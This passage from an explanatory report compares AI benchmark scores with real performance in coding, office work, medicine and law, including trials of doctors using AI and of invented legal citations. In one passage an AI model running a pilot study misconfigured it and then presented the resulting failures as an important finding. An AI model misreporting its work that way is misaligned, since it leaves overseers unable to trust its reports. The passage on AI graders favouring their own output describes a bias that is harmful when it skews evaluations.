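| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These four models' scores span 10 points on the older version and 28 points on the newer one. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from stricter grading. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison.

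The share of the model's solutions that clear every blocker must be at least as high as its score of 49.1%, and is probably higher. For example, if 65% cleared every blocker and those earned three quarters of the points on average, the score would be about 49%. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's work.

Human programmers would not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the originals. The benchmark is therefore stricter than the maintainers were. Lu and colleagues report no human score for the first version, so that version can't show whether AI is better or worse than professional programmers.

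Outsiders also have few ways to check the results. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's page on an earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, rates it "Not enough info". Still, FrontierCode grades much more of what a maintainer cares about than SWE-bench does, and it is the better guide to whether a change is ready to use.

### High averages and no acceptable work

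Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) applies the same idea to office work. It argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs, even when experts have built them carefully. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho instead tried handing over some of his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them.

The group ran a larger test in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

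The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that every task would still have been "rejected or revised" if a person had submitted it.

A second round in November tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks, so the index did not predict the 17-point difference between them.

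A model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work, because the average is the share of requirements met, while an employer accepts or rejects a whole piece of work. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in only about 14% of its reports (0.82¹⁰). In practice some requirements are much harder than others, which can make the result worse. A model that always meets nine easy requirements and never meets the tenth will average 90% but never produce an acceptable report.

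Requirements also differ in how much they matter. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, it set the tested models' output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report like that may meet most items on a checklist and still be wrong about its main result.

Hong and colleagues warn that models that meet 65% of the requirements are not necessarily 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier ones. Work that meets most requirements can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the faults.

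The October test makes the models look worse than they might in ordinary use. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do makes its failure on the rest less surprising. The models also couldn't revise their work after comments from colleagues, as employees do, and a good employee's first draft might fail the same standard.

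Whether a model passes also depends on the standard chosen. In November, two Claude models met Epoch AI's expectations for a contractor on a data center analysis task, but not those for an employee.

### Right once and right every time

So far the question has been whether one piece of work is good enough. An employer who uses a system every day also needs to know how often it will fail on work it can usually do.

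*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions.

The drop of about 11 points between the two figures means that many mistakes were on questions the model answered correctly at other times, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. If each model always failed on the same few questions, the two figures would be about the same, and a user could learn which questions not to give it. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower.

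Small failure rates add up in work with many steps. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is *pⁿ*. A system that does each step right 97% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of finishing ten steps without a mistake.

| Steps in the job | 97% right at each step | 99% right at each step |
|---|---|---|
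| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |
| 50 | 22% | 61% |

A system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish ten steps without a mistake 95% of the time. A benchmark of single questions may barely distinguish 97% accuracy from 99.5%, but that difference determines whether someone has to supervise the work.

The steps in a real job are rarely independent. If mistakes cluster in a few difficult jobs, more jobs will have no mistakes and the overall success rate will be higher than in the table. A system may also notice a mistake and correct it, as coding agents often do when a test fails. The calculation is most useful for jobs in which nothing reveals an error until the end.

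### When an AI does the grading

Human graders can judge clarity, thoroughness and fit, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask an AI model to grade answers against written criteria. Microsoft's diagnostic test used an AI grader to compare diagnoses, and FrontierCode uses one to review code.

AI graders can be fairly accurate when the criteria are specific. Microsoft's physicians rarely disagreed with its grader, which compared answers with the published diagnosis. Grading is harder without a reference answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough idea of the difference, because AI agents and experienced engineers both looked for broken tasks. The AI-assisted review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. They differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified this as the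 most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

An AI grader may also favor answers that resemble its own. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the same bias affects grading, a model can gain points for writing like the grader, and a human expert or a different kind of system can lose points for writing differently. The scoring is then circular, because one AI is scored against another's standard for a good answer.

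In 2026, critics called a *Nature Medicine* comparison of general and specialized medical AI models circular, which its authors disputed. The worry in such a comparison is that a general model used as the grader might favor the long, thorough answers that general models tend to write, while a doctor might prefer a short answer with a reference. Running the same grader on more questions can't settle the matter, because any bias would remain.

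Researchers can check for the bias directly by having doctors grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them. They can also repeat the grading with models from several companies to see whether the ranking changes, though models trained on similar text may share the same preferences. For Cognition's FrontierCode, each task's writer also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. A doctor could test the grading of medical answers in the same way, by writing one answer that is fluent but dangerous and another that is correct but blunt.

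## What happens when people use the AI's answer

Most of the scores so far come from AI systems working alone. In ordinary use, a person has to give the AI the right facts, recognize a right answer and reject a wrong one. Any of these steps can fail, so assisted performance is not simply the higher of the person's score and the AI's.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They could then keep or change their answer. The published figures imply that their 736 decisions divide as follows.

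| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473 | 171 |
| CORA wrong | 48 | 44 |

On their own, the physicians were right 521 times (70.8%). With CORA's help, they were right 608 times (82.6%), which was still fewer than the 644 (87.5%) CORA got right alone. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right 692 times (94.0%).

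In the 171 cases where only CORA was right, the physicians switched to its answer 110 times and rejected it 61 times. In the 48 cases where only the physicians were right, they kept their answer 31 times. People who use an AI will generally outscore it only if the mistakes they catch outnumber the correct answers they reject. This gets harder as the AI improves, because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Medical advice for the public

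In one experiment, far more of the AI's ability was lost when people without medical training used it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

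The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used an AI model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with a different model for each group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from a list that four doctors had drawn up.

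| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of their conversations with users, and at most about 35% of users' final answers included one. The control group, who used their usual sources, did better. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which means a little under half of them named one.

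To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. In two other conversations, GPT-4o users each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Doctors treat sudden onset as a warning sign, but a patient may not know to mention it.

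Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users did only slightly better than chance.

For a real patient, choosing the right service matters more than naming the condition. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller on this task, partly because the models were worse at it than at naming conditions. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in under 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

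The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone in real pain would have more reason to read the answer carefully, and could report symptoms that nobody had written into a scenario. But the participants had a full written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't.

### Cheaper tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. For every combination of model and scenario, the model scored higher on these questions than its users did at naming a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%.

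The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

The tests described earlier, in which a model interviews a simulated patient, can measure how well the model asks questions, but they may underestimate how much real people leave out or misunderstand.

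### Trials with doctors

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' scores in the first well-known trial, although one would expect doctors to lose less of the AI's accuracy because they know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial, in which Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 in addition to the usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had asked poor questions, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct advice, but did not test these explanations.

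The same group's later trial on treatment decisions found a modest benefit from GPT-4, which the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports as 6.5 points.

Other researchers then tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), customized GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors by giving either a first or a second opinion. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance in a lower-middle-income country after a course on using AI. Physicians scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, the largest gain in these trials. The physicians and cases also differed from those in earlier trials, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the course.

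In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report those results alongside their own trial of GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. Their 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists. Those in the AI group wrote down up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their list.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
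|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Doctors did better with AI in the three later trials, but in all four, the AI alone outperformed doctors using it. The rows can't be compared because the cases and scoring differ. The control group in the kidney trial had no other references to consult, which probably makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it would be in a hospital. Within the AI group, scores rose from 25.4% on the first answer to 57.5% on the revised one, but that comparison overstates the AI's benefit even more. The group without AI scored 37.2%, so doctors who knew they could revise their first answer may have put less effort into it.

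Doctors don't always use the AI help available to them. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with newer models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 general physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The physicians could use GPT-5.4 for some of the cases. Their plans were modestly better with AI but still scored below those of leading models working alone. Some physicians never opened the chat. Those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case and often left good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the model's own.

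The scoring may exaggerate this missed opportunity. Among the AI systems tested, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, so longer plans tend to score better. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a physician may not have thought necessary to write down.

### Trusting the AI too little or too much

People under-rely on an AI when they reject correct advice, and over-rely on it when they accept wrong advice.

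The kidney trial is a clear example of under-reliance, because the doctors would have scored higher if they had trusted GPT-5 more. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected only 85 of them (47.8%). They were much better at keeping right answers. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

The dermatology experiment shows how over-reliance can arise. CORA lists sources with its answers, and physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if one did.

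Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the misleading sources may have appeared mainly on questions where the physicians were already unsure. The pattern is still worrying because developers add sources so that doctors can check an answer. Convincing sources also had a benefit, because physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34.0% of the time when none did.

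Telling doctors to trust AI more will lead them to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its correct ones, and telling them to trust it less will lead them to reject more of both. Doctors need some way to tell which answers are wrong.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. They took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

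The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, made them slightly more accurate.

The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes.

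- The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. This alone would only reduce the benefit.
- They treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI had looked at the same X-ray. This can make a reading worse.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist examines a shadow on an X-ray, dismisses it as harmless, and finds the X-ray clear. The AI then estimates a 30% chance of disease. If the AI often gives 30% to X-rays with that kind of harmless shadow, its estimate adds no information. A radiologist who becomes more suspicious anyway, because 30% is higher than 10%, may raise a false alarm.

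The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, so the results are better evidence of how people weigh predictions than of how good current systems are. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also finds that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

Doctors may respond to an AI differently as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully, and agreement rates can't show which. Patient mortality did not change.

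### When people and AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of such experiments, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

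People using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, a medium to large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person lowered its performance (effect size -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite one research team that ran the same experiment on several tasks.

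| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust the AI. The results of the dermatology experiment suggest that people can add little to a much stronger AI, because it leaves few mistakes for them to catch. Experts who use an AI are therefore most likely to fall short of its score when it beats experts in the headline comparison.

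The type of work also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 when people chose from a set of options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results from diagnosis may therefore not apply to drafting a contract or writing code.

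Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding and suggested a way to improve results. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health care studies and found that AI usually helped clinicians, but that the combination outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right.

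Without that feedback, people who saw the AI's explanations did 0.31 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero, so there may have been no benefit. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between them may explain the results. If feedback is the cause, hospitals would have to arrange it, because doctors often learn late or never whether a diagnosis was right.

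### Whether newer models solve the problem

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate could worsen its users' results, because users found it harder to predict when the AI would fail.

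The trials with doctors partly support the objection. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that doctors got almost no benefit from using GPT-4 for diagnosis, but more recent trials, including those with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, found that assistance helped. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that an AI tool also improved clinicians' decisions with real patients in Kenyan clinics. So it's no longer accurate to say that access to AI doesn't help doctors. But GPT-5 alone still scored about 20 points higher than the doctors who used it. None of these newer trials tested the public, whose results could have improved more or less than the doctors' did.

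Better questions from AI models would help users who don't know which facts matter, but current models still need to improve a lot. In the 2026 test by Ravenda and colleagues described earlier, every model did much worse when it had to ask for the facts. This is evidence against the related objection that newer models already ask good enough questions to make up for what users don't know.

Better questions would solve only part of the problem. In the UK experiment, users' final answers contained a relevant condition about half as often as their conversations with the models did. Suppose perfect questioning had raised the share of conversations containing one to 94.9%, the rate the models achieved alone. If users had carried over the answer at the same rate as before, under 48% of their final answers would have contained a relevant condition, about the same as in the control group. To do better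 than a search engine, the models would also have to help people recognize the right answer, perhaps by giving a single diagnosis and explaining why it fits.

### Letting the AI act alone

If AI scores higher alone than with a doctor, that could also be an argument for removing the doctor. A paper described by epocrates, a medical reference service, argues that AI alone may soon provide better care on five cognitive medical tasks than doctors can, with or without AI. Two of the paper's four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care, but the trials above are consistent with their argument.

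How widely the argument applies depends on who supplies the facts. In the UK experiment, the models scored 94.9% on scenarios that doctors had written. A patient at home has no such text to paste in, so the realistic choice is between different ways of getting the facts from that patient. The trials with doctors also used written cases, so the same limit applies to them. It applies less to X-rays, because software can receive the image directly.

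AI systems working alone also make dangerous mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that following an AI's advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37%, so where there is no doctor, even a flawed system may be better than no advice.

Removing people also means losing the correct answers that only they would have given. In the dermatology experiment, perfect use of both people's answers and CORA's would have achieved 94.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. In the chest X-ray experiment, correctly combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' judgments would also have outperformed the AI alone.

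Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the cases instead. They calculated the best way to assign each X-ray based on the AI's prediction, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would go to radiologists working with the AI.

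## What it costs to check AI work

Checking whether an AI's draft is right before relying on it takes time and skill. Headline comparisons usually leave this work out, because the researchers who score a test already know the answers. Lawyers and programmers doing new work have no answer key, and if checking takes long enough, even a very accurate system will save them no time.

### A simple model of checking time

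Suppose a person asks an AI to do a task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is wrong. On average, this takes

time with AI = prompting time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to redo the task)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Prompting an AI to do it takes 5 minutes, and the AI succeeds 80% of the time. When it fails, a person does the task by hand. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average total is 5 + 20 + (0.2 × 60) = 37 minutes, which saves 23. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average total is 62 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand, even though the AI is equally accurate.

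| AI's success rate | 5-minute check | 20-minute check | 45-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 55 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 37 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 28 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |

With an 80% success rate, the AI saves time only if checking takes less than 43 minutes. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% saves 9 minutes per task, while cutting the check from 45 minutes to 20 saves 25. Even an AI that never fails saves only 10 minutes if checking its answer takes 45 minutes (bottom row).

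In the model, checking catches every error. Suppose instead that the 20-minute check catches nine failures in ten, so 2% of tasks go out with a mistake that takes 40 hours to fix. Fixing these mistakes takes an average of 48 minutes per task, and the total rises from 37 minutes to about 84. But someone who works without AI and, in 1% of tasks, makes a mistake that takes 40 hours to fix also needs an average of 84 minutes per task. A fair comparison therefore has to count the mistakes that remain in finished work, both with and without AI.

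The model understates AI's usefulness in some ways. People can often repair a faulty draft faster than they can start again, and they can keep the AI for tasks that are quick to check. But the model also leaves out some of the time people spend using AI, such as time spent on a second and third prompt before they give up.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and companies sell AI tools that search for those decisions. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a database of real legal documents, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. Some companies advertised this method as a cure for hallucinations, false material that a model makes up.

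Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put about 200 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database. Some were ordinary research questions, some had answers that depended on the state or on a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented from a decision the judge had joined. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

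The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which did so in 43% of its answers, but none came close to zero. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range as evidence that such tools make things up. But the range comes from 2024 tests that included questions meant to mislead the tools, so it doesn't measure how often today's products fail in daily use. The October 2025 Vals test described earlier used different questions and scoring, so it can't show how far error rates have fallen. Its results suggest, though, that AI tools still got a good deal wrong.

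A lawyer using an AI tool that gets 17% of its answers wrong has to check all of them, because the wrong answers look like the right ones.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known failure to check AI work occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers, who had limited access to federal decisions, used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the false cases.

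The details come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI (*AI Hallucination Cases*). The count therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it either, because the number of filings that involved AI is unknown.

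New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October.

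*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the offenders had most often used chatbots. The count is therefore mainly evidence about chatbots, not about the specialized tools in the Stanford test.

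Courts have responded with penalties and new rules. According to UNC Law Library, one US state now requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case over three filings and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs. In Delaware, a judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

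When lawyers don't check AI's work, their opponents and the judge have to. In another case, a New York judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A study that timed only how long the attorney took to write the filings would not have counted this cost.

### Why a plausible citation is costly to check

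An invented citation has the same form as a real one, with the names of the parties, a court, a year and a page number. A lawyer who suspects that one citation in a brief of 30 is false therefore has to look up all 30. That check rules out only the first of the four kinds of mistake that Hicks lists.

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation in a free database |
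| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A later court overturned the decision or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand, usually by paid subscription |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

If a lookup takes one minute and reading the relevant part of a decision takes ten, 30 citations take half an hour to look up and five hours to read. Software can do most of the lookup work. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, runs a service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Reading is harder to speed up because it requires judging whether a decision supports the particular argument.

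As AI improves, more of its remaining mistakes may be ones that take a lot of work to catch. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they didn't need to, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors can look like ordinary legal writing. Charlotin's database consists mostly of fake citations, so we can't tell from its falling numbers whether the subtler mistakes are becoming rarer too.

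People also miss errors when they have good reason to look for them. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

Scientific papers have a similar problem. References are among the easiest parts of a paper to verify, but that doesn't help if everyone assumes someone else has checked them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

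### Trials of AI help with legal work

The court cases show what happens when checking fails, but they don't show whether AI saves lawyers time overall. Randomized trials are better evidence on that question, and they have found clear benefits.

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students do four tasks, such as drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 took roughly 12% to 32% less time, depending on the task. The quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

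Schwarcz and colleagues then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. This time both tools made the work significantly better as well as faster. Productivity, meaning quality relative to time, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The gains were especially large on complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint.

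Productivity gains of this kind are easy to mistake for time savings. If a student's score rises from 4 points to 5 and the time falls from 120 minutes to 100, productivity in points per minute rises by 50%, but the time falls by only 17%.

The students' times included any checking they chose to do, so the trials measured part of the time needed to check AI work. The trials also recorded some of the errors that remained. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. The difference is probably because Vincent AI searches real legal sources. This suggests that a well-designed tool can speed up legal work without adding invented material.

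The trials could not measure the consequences of the mistakes that remained, since no client or judge relied on the work. Students also have more to gain from a good first draft than a specialist who has written the same kind of letter for twenty years. The next trial tested programmers with that kind of experience.

### METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers

METR, whose study of maintainers appeared earlier, ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

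The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
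4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, and usually submitted it to another programmer for review.
5. The developer reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

The developers chose the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they could not give themselves easier work when they had it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, according to the developers' forecasts, and the estimate adjusts for this. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34%.

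Almost nobody had expected this.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time their work took, even after weeks of using it.

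### Where the developers' time went

Becker and colleagues labeled the developers' activity in screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

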